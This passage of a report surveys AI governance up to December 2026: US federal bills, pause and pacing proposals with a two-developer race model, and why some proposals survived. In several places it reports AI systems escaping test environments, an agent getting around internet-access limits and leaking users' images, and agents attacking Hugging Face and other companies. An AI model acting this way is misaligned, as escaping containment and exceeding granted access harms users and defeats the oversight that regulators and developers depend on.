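Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that the bill came from the June draft, so the incident cannot explain most of its content, but the incident did affect what people wanted to add. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked for new language on containing models. In September, Senator Adam Schiff cited "rogue collusive AI agents" and said he wanted independent monitors inside AI companies (Schiff, 2026, *With AI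 Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). When Sara Jacobs announced the SAFE AI Act in November, she mentioned models that break out of test environments and hack other companies.

Companies lobbied for their own versions. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Hashim supports strict regulation, but the episode fits the older suspicion that companies like the idea of a regulator more than the powers a particular regulator would have.

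### The federal texts in December 2026

These were the main proposals:

| Text | Trigger | Who tests or audits | Power to block or correct | State laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Frontier models, with duties that vary by developer size | Independent auditors | Disclosure, audits and incident reports | Uniform national standards | Introduced 23 July; later revised |
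| FRONTIER Act, revised in November | Advanced models | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | Stronger state laws survive | Trahan's version; Obernolte has not formally joined |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models, including those for internal use | Government evaluators inside companies | The commerce secretary could block a release or order an emergency halt | Stronger state laws survive | Outline released 19 November; a draft for discussion |
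| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | Stronger state laws survive | Schiff introduced it on 3 December |
| "Kill switch" bill | Companies and models that the federal cybersecurity agency would define | No audit provision reported | The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in an emergency | No provision reported | Introduced 23 July |
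| Senate draft | Models with the most advanced capabilities | In dispute | The government could block unsafe models; companies could go to court | Overridden | Talks stalled in September |

Details of the revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act come mainly from *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes the original FRONTIER Act. Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement.

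The MONITOR Act is the only one of these that would set up a full licensing system. Under the others, a company could generally release a model unless officials stepped in. The difference matters most when officials are slow or short of staff, because a model they haven't reviewed could go on sale under a power to block but not under a licensing rule.

The "kill switch" bill has the clearest penalties. A developer without a way to shut its model down could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored a shutdown order could pay up to $20 million a day. But an order would come only after something had gone wrong, and a switch on the developer's own computers can't stop a copy running somewhere else.

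John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated the Senate draft, which would create a duty of care requiring companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The negotiators considered letting the commerce secretary ask for proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that government experts take part. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

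Preemption changed faster than anything else. The June draft would have suspended state laws for three years, but by December none of the three most detailed bills would override stronger state laws. Jacobs described her bill as "a floor – not a ceiling". If Congress passed any of the three, California could still revive something like SB 1047.

### Old designs in the new bills

The MONITOR Act resembles Tutt's premarket approval but would cover only the most advanced models, while his agency could have reviewed a hiring program or a car. The SAFE AI Act's use of resident evaluators resembles the continuous monitoring Ben Shneiderman wanted to borrow from bank supervision. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Matthew Scherer relied on liability too, but as an alternative to a ban, whereas the SAFE AI Act would combine the two.

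These resemblances do not show that the earlier proposals influenced the sponsors. In their own explanations, Jacobs and Schiff cite recent incidents and companies that write their own rules, not law review articles from 2016. None of the four earlier designs regulated only the largest developers, and that idea more likely came from Altman's testimony and the 2023 work on frontier models.

Some of the powers in the SAFE AI Act are entirely new. The Commerce Department's AI centre could limit how quickly a company's models gain capabilities, or how much computing power and other resources go into building them. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The centre could intervene while a company was still building a model, whereas Tutt's agency would have judged the finished program.

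None of these texts was law in early December. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found in September that no AI bill had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to start again in a Congress under Democratic control. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects more investigations of AI companies in that Congress and advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. Most of the SAFE AI Act's requirements would take effect 18 months after it became law, which would be July 2028 even if Congress passed it in the first week of January.

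## 2015–2026: Pausing AI research, first rejected and then revived

The SAFE AI Act would let officials limit how quickly a company's models gain capabilities. In 2015, few people who worried about catastrophic AI asked for anything like that. They had considered slowing or stopping research, but most thought it would not work.

### The options in 2015

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy collected the ideas then in circulation in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015). Some were technical, such as confining an AI to a sealed computer. Others would have restricted the people doing the research:

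- review boards would examine AI projects in advance, much as ethics committees examine medical experiments
- governments would watch for secret projects
- manufacturers would stop making more powerful computer hardware
- everyone would give up general AI, which the survey called relinquishment

Sotala and Yampolskiy did not consider relinquishment viable, because they knew of no comparable general-purpose technology that people had given up for good. They were less pessimistic about finding secret projects, since advanced research tends to need large investments, which a government might notice without spying on everyone.

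The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave more importance to the order in which technologies arrive. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he argued that people should slow dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them. He doubted that anyone could block an important technology forever while science continued.

Suppose dangerous AI is 20 years away and a reliable way to control it is 25 years away. A five-year halt to all AI research would delay both and leave the same five-year gap. Funding that brought the control method forward by six years would close the gap. Halting only the dangerous research would also close it, but much of the research on controlling AI requires experiments on capable AI.

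### Why most researchers rejected a pause

The biologists who paused their DNA experiments in 1974 could name the experiments to stop, but nobody could say where dangerous AI research began. There was no clear line between an ordinary program and the beginnings of a general one, so a rule against "general AI" would have stopped either almost nothing or a large part of computer science.

Verifying a pause was just as difficult. A laboratory could announce one and carry on undetected, since its researchers used the same kinds of computer as everyone else. Sotala and Yampolskiy also warned that a single country's refusal might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and that limits in one country might encourage others to go faster.

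That led to the fear that if the most safety-conscious group paused, a more reckless one would build the technology first.

### A race between two developers

An example with invented numbers illustrates this argument. Developers A and B are racing to build general AI, and winning is worth 100. Each can pause to work on safety or continue. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but if only one continues, it wins. Neither collects the prize if there is a catastrophe, and the risk of one is 10% if both pause and 40% if either continues.

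For example, if both pause, A can expect 0.9 × 50 = 45. The last column adds a further loss of 100 for A if there is a catastrophe.

| Choices | A's result if a catastrophe costs only the prize | A's result if it also costs A 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 45 | 35 |
| Only A continues | 60 | 20 |
| Only A pauses | 0 | −40 |
| Both continue | 30 | −10 |

If a catastrophe means only that they lose the prize, A does better by continuing whether or not B pauses. The same is true for B, so both continue and get 30, although they would have got 45 if both had paused.

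With the extra loss of 100 from a catastrophe, A prefers to pause if B pauses, but still prefers to continue if B continues, because A's pausing does not make B any safer. A prefers a joint pause whenever the extra loss is above 50. If p is the probability that B will pause, A should pause only if 35p − 40(1 − p) is greater than 20p − 10(1 − p), which means p must be above two-thirds. Two developers who would both like to pause can therefore end up racing if they do not trust each other enough.

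If inspectors have a probability d of catching a developer that secretly continues, early enough for the other to resume on equal terms, the trust A needs falls to two-thirds of (1 − d). If they catch 90% of cheaters, A should pause even if it thinks B has only a 7% chance of keeping its word. Inspections can also restrain a developer that cares only about the prize. Cheating on a partner that has paused would earn it 60 − 30d, which is less than 45 if inspectors catch more than half of cheaters.

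Real inspectors might be too late, and there are more than two developers. If five rivals each independently have a 90% chance of keeping a promise, the chance that all five do is only 59%.

The kind of information developers have about each other also matters. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed a more detailed model of a race and found that the danger increased when teams knew more about each other's capabilities. A developer can stop without falling behind if it learns that its rival has stopped, but it may cut corners to catch up if it learns that the rival is slightly ahead.

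### Two narrower ideas from 2018

In a 2018 paper for the European Parliament's research service, Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher who later criticised the EU's ethics guidelines, asked the EU to ban research that aims to create conscious machines or risks doing so, and to seek international agreements. He feared that such machines might suffer, and that people could copy them in huge numbers. In 2021 he proposed a global moratorium on such research until 2050.

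No government has adopted either version, and the AI Act has no rule on conscious machines. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness, so a laboratory could not tell whether its next model "risked" consciousness and would be covered by the proposal.

In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

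In the two-developer race, this promise would remove the trailing developer's reason to cut corners. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is safe enough and close enough, and it has never announced that any rival qualifies. In September 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* by the technology critic Karpf (2026) described Anthropic as winning the AI race. Anthropic has always presented itself as safety-conscious, yet OpenAI and Anthropic remained competitors.

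### The six-month letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter proposed that the pause be public and verifiable and include all key developers, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio.

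No leading company paused in response, and no government imposed a moratorium. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as agreement with the letter, which he thought lacked technical detail. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Google released its first Gemini models in December.

The old objections still applied. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or the computation used to train it, so a rival could not easily tell which models counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories wanted verification but did not explain how it would work.

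Dario Amodei later raised a different objection, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause in 2023 would have "made little sense" because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn how to control later ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good reason to doubt that six months would have produced much technical progress, but a weaker reply to the letter's other request, that developers spend the time agreeing on shared safety rules and helping governments build oversight.

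### From a ban on superintelligence to pacing

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not. Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement set no end date and would have let companies keep improving less capable systems.

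In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the main statement that year. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. They thought AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results.

The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The tools would make it possible to slow down later, but the employees did not ask anyone to stop. They justified the request with the race argument, that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing such mechanisms before the government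 got involved.

Amodei had been more sceptical in January. Quartz summarised his essay that month, *The Adolescence of Technology*, as concluding that nobody inside the race could be trusted to slow it down. By September he thought companies had to slow down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

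Under his September plan, evaluators would work inside every frontier company, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He wrote that this pacing did not mean halting training.

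According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, Musk replied that Amodei was "right", and Altman also favoured slowing down. Others wanted a complete halt, and in 2026 over 60 civil society organisations and experts called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

### Objections from both sides

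President Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. The Chinese foreign ministry accused the companies of "fearmongering". TechRadar noted that Amodei's essay had called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world, which probably did not help persuade Beijing. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought an agreement might be harder to reach than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

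Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, but he put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If only American companies slowed down by a year or two, they would probably lose the lead. He wants to keep restricting exports to China, which might widen the gap, but otherwise his plan depends on China slowing down as well.

Karpf accepted that a commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it would benefit from a slowdown that kept every company in its current position. The objection is weaker against steps that Anthropic takes alone, because those give its rivals time to catch up.

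Alex Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, thought Amodei asked for too little. In June he had criticised an earlier policy essay by Amodei, arguing that governments had to restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, and that rules on its release would not prevent a catastrophe. In November Amodei moved some way towards this position. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed an American law with risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators inside companies and limits on how far AI could improve itself. The law would also let the government block the training of models that reached certain capabilities without better safety measures. But Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

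### Finding something to limit

A pacing agreement needs a measure that companies and inspectors can both use. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These figures would show whether development was speeding up, but they would not directly measure how capable a model is.

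In November, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested doing that with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of 25%, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random from four words. At 50%, its perplexity is 2. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which would fall from 1.39 to 0.69.

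Pachocki published OpenAI's results since GPT-3.5. He proposed that companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and that each company not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), called loss a good candidate for one of several measures.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) thought loss was an excellent research tool but had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss is measured after the first stage of training, before the model learns to solve science problems and write code through reinforcement learning. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss while later training made its model much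 better at hacking.

A limit on computation, like the threshold in California's law, has the opposite weakness of going out of date as training becomes more efficient.

Testing abilities directly would avoid some of these problems, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research were becoming harder to measure. Defining the danger line that was missing in 2015 is now partly a technical problem. Researchers have several candidates, but each leaves something out.

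Checking has improved more than measurement because evaluators now have access to internal information at some companies. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that rivals may learn little of what evaluators see. Although METR could state its main conclusions freely, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. In the two-developer race, B would therefore have to trust the inspector's word that A had paused.

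Redaction has a safety rationale and is not simply an excuse for secrecy. Armstrong and his colleagues had found that knowing more about a rival's capabilities could make a race more dangerous, and Pachocki admitted that OpenAI's loss curve gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. An inspector who reported only whether a company had crossed an agreed limit would reveal less.

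### What companies and governments have committed to

The calls differ in when anyone would have to stop:

| Call | Request | Timing | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | No training beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | Halt at once | No leading company complied |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | No superintelligence without scientific agreement and public support | Halt before a future point | No ban |
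| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | International tools for pacing automated AI research | Build the means to slow down later | No agreed limits |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Evaluators, common limits, talks with China | Slow down without halting | Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI; no common limits |
| Organisations and experts, 2026 | Global moratorium on frontier AI | Halt | No moratorium |

Anthropic has made the most specific commitments. It postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors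 do not seem to have expected the delay to do much harm.

The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic can reverse these measures on its own. The day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

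OpenAI has paused training after incidents involving its models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI later disclosed that in September it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable model. *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relayed a TechCrunch report, linked the September pause to a series of incidents. In one, an agent got around limits on its internet access and leaked users' images.

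On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed capping how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising the cap as confidence in safety methods grew. They wanted companies to prove that their safeguards matched their models' abilities, but did not say who would enforce this.

No government has committed to a halt or a slower pace. The White House accord of September is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. It has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help the two governments build trust, but it would not limit what either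 country develops. Members of Congress have proposed powers to stop a model in an emergency, but these are not yet law.

American officials have asked for one much narrower pause, which, like the one biologists sought in 1974, applied to specific research. The National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in Ghosts in the Machine's *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (2026).

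## What determined which proposals survived

By December 2026, no government had ordered a pause in AI research, but Canadian government departments had to assess their software before using it. Both measures had been proposed by 2018. At least six explanations could account for the difference in outcome, and they imply different outcomes for many of the other proposals.

### Six explanations

The simplest explanation is how well a proposal fit existing law and agencies. An official who already has the authority, staff and budget for similar work can take on a new task with an amendment or a directive. A proposal should therefore survive if an existing body can carry it out, and fail if a legislature has to create a new one.

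The burden a proposal places on powerful companies may matter more. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation often serves the companies it regulates, because a few firms with a lot at stake fight harder over a rule than millions of consumers who each have little at stake. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, point out that this can happen without corruption. Companies often know more than their regulators, hire from them and influence which problems regulators consider. On this view, the proposals that survive are the ones that burden powerful companies least.

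The American political scientist John Kingdon emphasised timing. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he described a "policy window", a short period when a recognised problem, a worked-out proposal and favourable politics come together. A disaster can open one, so a proposal should survive if it is ready when a shock occurs. Carvão and colleagues describe a related problem, the Collingridge dilemma. Governments can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is expensive.

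An inspector also needs something to check, such as a number, a document or an easily recognised practice. If measurement is the deciding factor, proposals survive when a rule can specify what to look for.

Rivalry between states could override these other factors. A government may refuse to limit an activity it expects a rival to continue, so proposals that affect military or economic strength are likely to fail unless the rival accepts them too.

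Finally, people who disagree can sign the same vaguely worded text because each can read their own meaning into it. If so, vague proposals should survive and precise ones should fail, which is nearly the opposite of the prediction about measurement.

### Adding rules and converting institutions

A proposal can fit existing law in two ways, which Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen distinguished in *Beyond Continuity* (2005). In layering, legislators add a new rule beside the old ones. In conversion, officials use an existing institution for a new purpose, sometimes without changing its rules.

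New York's hiring audits are an example of layering. The city added an audit without changing discrimination law, so nobody who relied on the old law had a reason to object.

The clearest case of an existing power being converted to AI oversight came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, in a way that took two Anthropic models off the market. Congress had passed no law on blocking the release of a model. The department could act quickly this way, but it could also reverse its decision quickly, and it lifted the controls the same month.

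The AI Act is a new statute, but it uses a product-safety system designed for toys and lifts to protect job applicants from discrimination. An institution adapted to a new purpose tends to keep its old practices, such as letting manufacturers check their own products.

### The explanations against the record

In the table below, a family of proposals counts as "in force" if some version of it bound somebody by December 2026. An explanation holds if its prediction matches that outcome. It fails if the prediction doesn't match, or if two versions of a proposal differed in the relevant factor, such as cost, and neither survived. "Unclear" means the explanation makes no definite prediction or the evidence is too mixed to judge.

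| Proposals | In force? | Fit | Cost | Shock | Measurement | Rivalry | Vagueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agency for AI | No | Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds | Unclear | Holds |
| Company ethics boards | No | Unclear | Fails | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Statements of principle | In part | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Impact assessments, audits, explanations | Yes | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds | Fails |
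| National advisory bodies | No, in Britain | Fails | Fails | Unclear | Unclear | Fails | Fails |
| European law on robots | Yes, much changed | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| International AI body | Panels only | Holds | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Holds | Holds |
| Ban on autonomous weapons | No | Fails | Unclear | Fails | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Licensing and premarket approval | No, for frontier models in the US | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds | Unclear | Holds |
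| Pause in AI research | No | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds | Fails |

Fit and measurement are the best predictors of which proposals survived, with seven correct predictions each out of ten. That is only one more than predicting that every proposal would fail, which would have been correct for six.

In the table, having a measure predicts survival in every case, but this is partly hindsight, because legislators can invent a measure when they want one. European negotiators chose 10^25 operations as a sign of systemic risk, and Chinese officials set a minimum of 96% for the share of sampled training data that had to be acceptable. A proposal may therefore lack a measure because nobody with the power to write one wanted the rule.

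Vagueness poorly explains which proposals survived, when survival is judged by whether anyone is bound. The Asilomar Principles that later had counterparts in law were mostly the precise ones. Vagueness does explain very well why California's legislature endorsed the Principles without a single vote against.

Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation is a counterexample to four of the six explanations. It cost companies little, needed no new law, did not weaken the country against its rivals and had a very broad remit, yet ministers closed it. They could do so without asking Parliament, and they had become more interested in testing frontier models. The explanations are mainly about how a proposal gets started, but to survive, an institution also needs someone who would lose out if it closed and is able to object.

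American rules on federal AI show a similar pattern. The requirement to list AI systems outlasted two changes of president, while the requirement to notify the public lasted about a year. Gaikwad and colleagues use the term "visibility-first governance" for the general pattern, in which rules that inform the government about its own systems take effect before people get any right they can use. An inventory is useful to officials, but a right to notice mostly gives them more work.

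### Wide support and no treaty

The proposed ban on autonomous weapons had plenty of support and an institution ready for it, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In October 2026, 163 countries voted for negotiations. Halfway through the November conference, 98 countries backed a legally binding text (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The convention's 128 countries will instead keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

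Rivalry explains why Russia and the United States objected, but their objections were enough mainly because the members decide by consensus. If each of the 128 members were 99% likely to accept a text and decided independently, all of them would accept it only about 28% of the time (0.99^128 ≈ 0.28). Real governments don't decide independently, and Russia's refusal was not a matter of chance, but under a consensus rule even near-universal support is not enough. Løvold quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who blamed the consensus principle for "an empty agreement".

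A majority vote in another forum would get around the veto but would not make the objectors join. The decision rule is therefore a better explanation for the lack of a treaty than for why the largest armies have accepted no limits.

Vague wording helped at first. For more than a decade, governments with different aims could all repeat the phrase "meaningful human control". Agreement became much harder when the conference had to choose between "negotiate" and "elaborate", because that choice of wording had consequences.

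### An expensive law that passed

The AI Act survived the lobbying against it, so cost to companies did not decide everything. The voting rule mattered here too. Governments that want to block such an EU law generally need at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy, which opposed binding rules on general-purpose models, have almost half the population but are only three countries. They could not block the law alone, but they had a strong bargaining position because they needed only one ally to stop it. Many companies also had a reason to accept a single European law if the alternative was 27 national ones.

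Cost explains what a law contains and when it applies better than it explains whether the law passes. The AI Act's heaviest duties cover only the largest models, and its rules for hiring software have been delayed. California, New York and Colorado ended up with weaker laws than their legislators first passed.

This revised explanation is hard to disprove because most laws get weaker in some respect between the first draft and the final vote, and companies are not always the reason. The useful cases are those where companies stood to gain from a change and did not get it. For example, the European Commission proposed to stop requiring makers to register systems they considered exempt from the high-risk duties, but legislators kept the requirement.

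### Shocks without statutes

ChatGPT drew legislators' attention to AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that the number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. Congress still passed no comprehensive law. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led to more demanding bills, none of which had become law by early December.

Kingdon's full account can explain this. The problem was obvious and there were several proposals, but Republicans and Democrats disagreed about state laws and about who should run the tests, so the political conditions for a law were missing. However, this reasoning can explain away any failed prediction, because people can judge whether the policy window was open by whether a law followed the shock.

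A more specific prediction, that shocks first move people who can act alone, is more accurate. Within months of GPT-4's release, Rishi Sunak set up a taskforce and then an institute, neither of which required a statute. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused training, and Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit evaluators. Legislators need majorities, which take longer to assemble than public attention usually lasts. However, a company or minister that acts alone can also undo the result without anyone else's agreement.

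### Predicting 48 real decisions

In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested whether public concern and cost to industry can predict which AI measures governments adopt. They collected 48 decisions from 2023 to 2025 by American states, national governments and unions of countries, and described each without hinting at the result. Language models played politicians, companies, voters and other groups with an interest in the measure. A model playing the government then used their positions to estimate the chance of adoption.

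The estimates were right for 37 of the 48 decisions, or 77%. Accuracy was 95% where the incentives clearly favoured one result and 66% on the harder cases. With so few decisions, the method's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 63% to 87%. Rewording the descriptions changed the prediction for four decisions.

The scoring was generous for measures that were still pending or had partly succeeded. It counted any estimate between 25% and 75% as correct, so the models could score with uncertain estimates.

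The models' training data may also have included these decisions. To check, Le and colleagues invented eight cases, and the models predicted all of them correctly. The researchers also reversed the incentives in five real cases, and each prediction changed accordingly. For example, the estimate for a vetoed frontier AI bill rose to 82% when the description placed it a week after a catastrophic AI attack. These checks show that the models can reason from incentives, but not that legislatures act on them, because Le and colleagues decided in advance what the incentives should produce.

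Counting enactments doesn't show whether a law took effect. The models gave a 35% chance to an anti-discrimination law that appears to be Colorado's, which counts as a mistake because the state enacted it. But Colorado replaced that law in 2026, before it took effect.

Le and colleagues explicitly rated public concern and cost for only 11 measures. They based the concern ratings on opinion polls and judged cost themselves. All three measures with high concern and low cost passed, including bans on AI voices in scam calls. Four of the five high-cost measures failed. The exception was a set of transparency rules for general-purpose models in a "regulatory union", presumably the EU.

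These 11 cases are better evidence about cost than about public concern. Five of the six cheaper measures passed, and cost alone correctly predicts nine of the 11 outcomes. High concern predicts eight, as does the combination of high concern and low cost. All three high-concern measures were cheap, so it is unclear whether high concern would have been enough to pass an expensive one. Even the result for cost could be chance, since a split at least this lopsided would occur about 7% of the time if cost made no difference.

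Le and colleagues present the 48-decision test in an appendix as superseded. Their newer benchmark scores predictions by averaging accuracy on adopted measures with accuracy on failed ones. A model given only information about the measure scored 80%, and one also given a list of earlier events scored 89%. A rule based only on the jurisdiction scored 86%.

Knowing who was deciding on a proposal was more useful for predicting its survival than knowing what it would do. This is partly because some jurisdictions in the collection supply mostly successes and others mostly failures. But it also fits the weapons talks and the AI Act, where the voting rules mattered a lot. The improvement from adding earlier events gives some support to Kingdon's emphasis on timing.

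### What happens to American bills

Most American AI bills fail. Le and colleagues found that 14 of 558 AI-related federal bills since 2015, or 2.5%, had become law. State bills pass more often, but not consistently. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* puts the state figure for 2023 at 14 of 191, or 7.3%.

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, counted 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 were enacted. Using a statistical model, they found that a state was less likely to adopt an AI law in a given year when unemployment and inflation were higher. They suggest that legislators did not want to appear to promote AI while voters worried about jobs and prices. They also found weaker evidence that a state was more likely to adopt an AI law when Democrats controlled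 the whole state government.

The inflation result calls for caution because Parinandi and colleagues used the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year. Their data therefore contain only a handful of different inflation rates, and anything else that changed across the country in those years, such as the pandemic, could have produced the same pattern.

They also found no sign that states copied their neighbours. That doesn't rule out copying, because advocates and companies circulate model bills nationally.

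In *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) sorted 386 bills from 2025 into three themes. States had passed 44 of the 114 bills on responsible governance (38.6%), compared with 15.5% of those on transparency and trust and a still lower share of those to protect individuals. Denford and colleagues suspect that the governance bills did well because they set up ordinary institutions that both parties could support. This favours the explanations based on fit and cost, since such bills mainly give work to officials.

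Denford and colleagues had also found in an earlier analysis that none of the year's many bills against sexual deepfakes and child abuse material had yet become law. Le and colleagues, however, treated a ban on such images as an easy success. Both can be right, because Le and colleagues looked at a well-known measure that passed, while Denford and colleagues counted every bill.

About 80% of the transparency bills were still active when Denford and colleagues stopped counting in October 2025, so the final pass rate could be quite different. The researchers then looked for combinations of conditions, such as income and party control, that were associated with bills not passing. With 50 states and six conditions, several combinations fit the data, and the researchers' explanations for each are mostly conjecture.

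A proposal's failure is also hard to interpret. *AI Watermarking* (2026) covers 43 American and European measures on labelling AI content. Seven became law, and most of the others lapsed when a legislative session ended. A bill that ran out of time may have had majority support, and its sponsor can introduce it again, so a study that counts it as rejected may partly be measuring how crowded the legislative calendar was.

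### Proving influence

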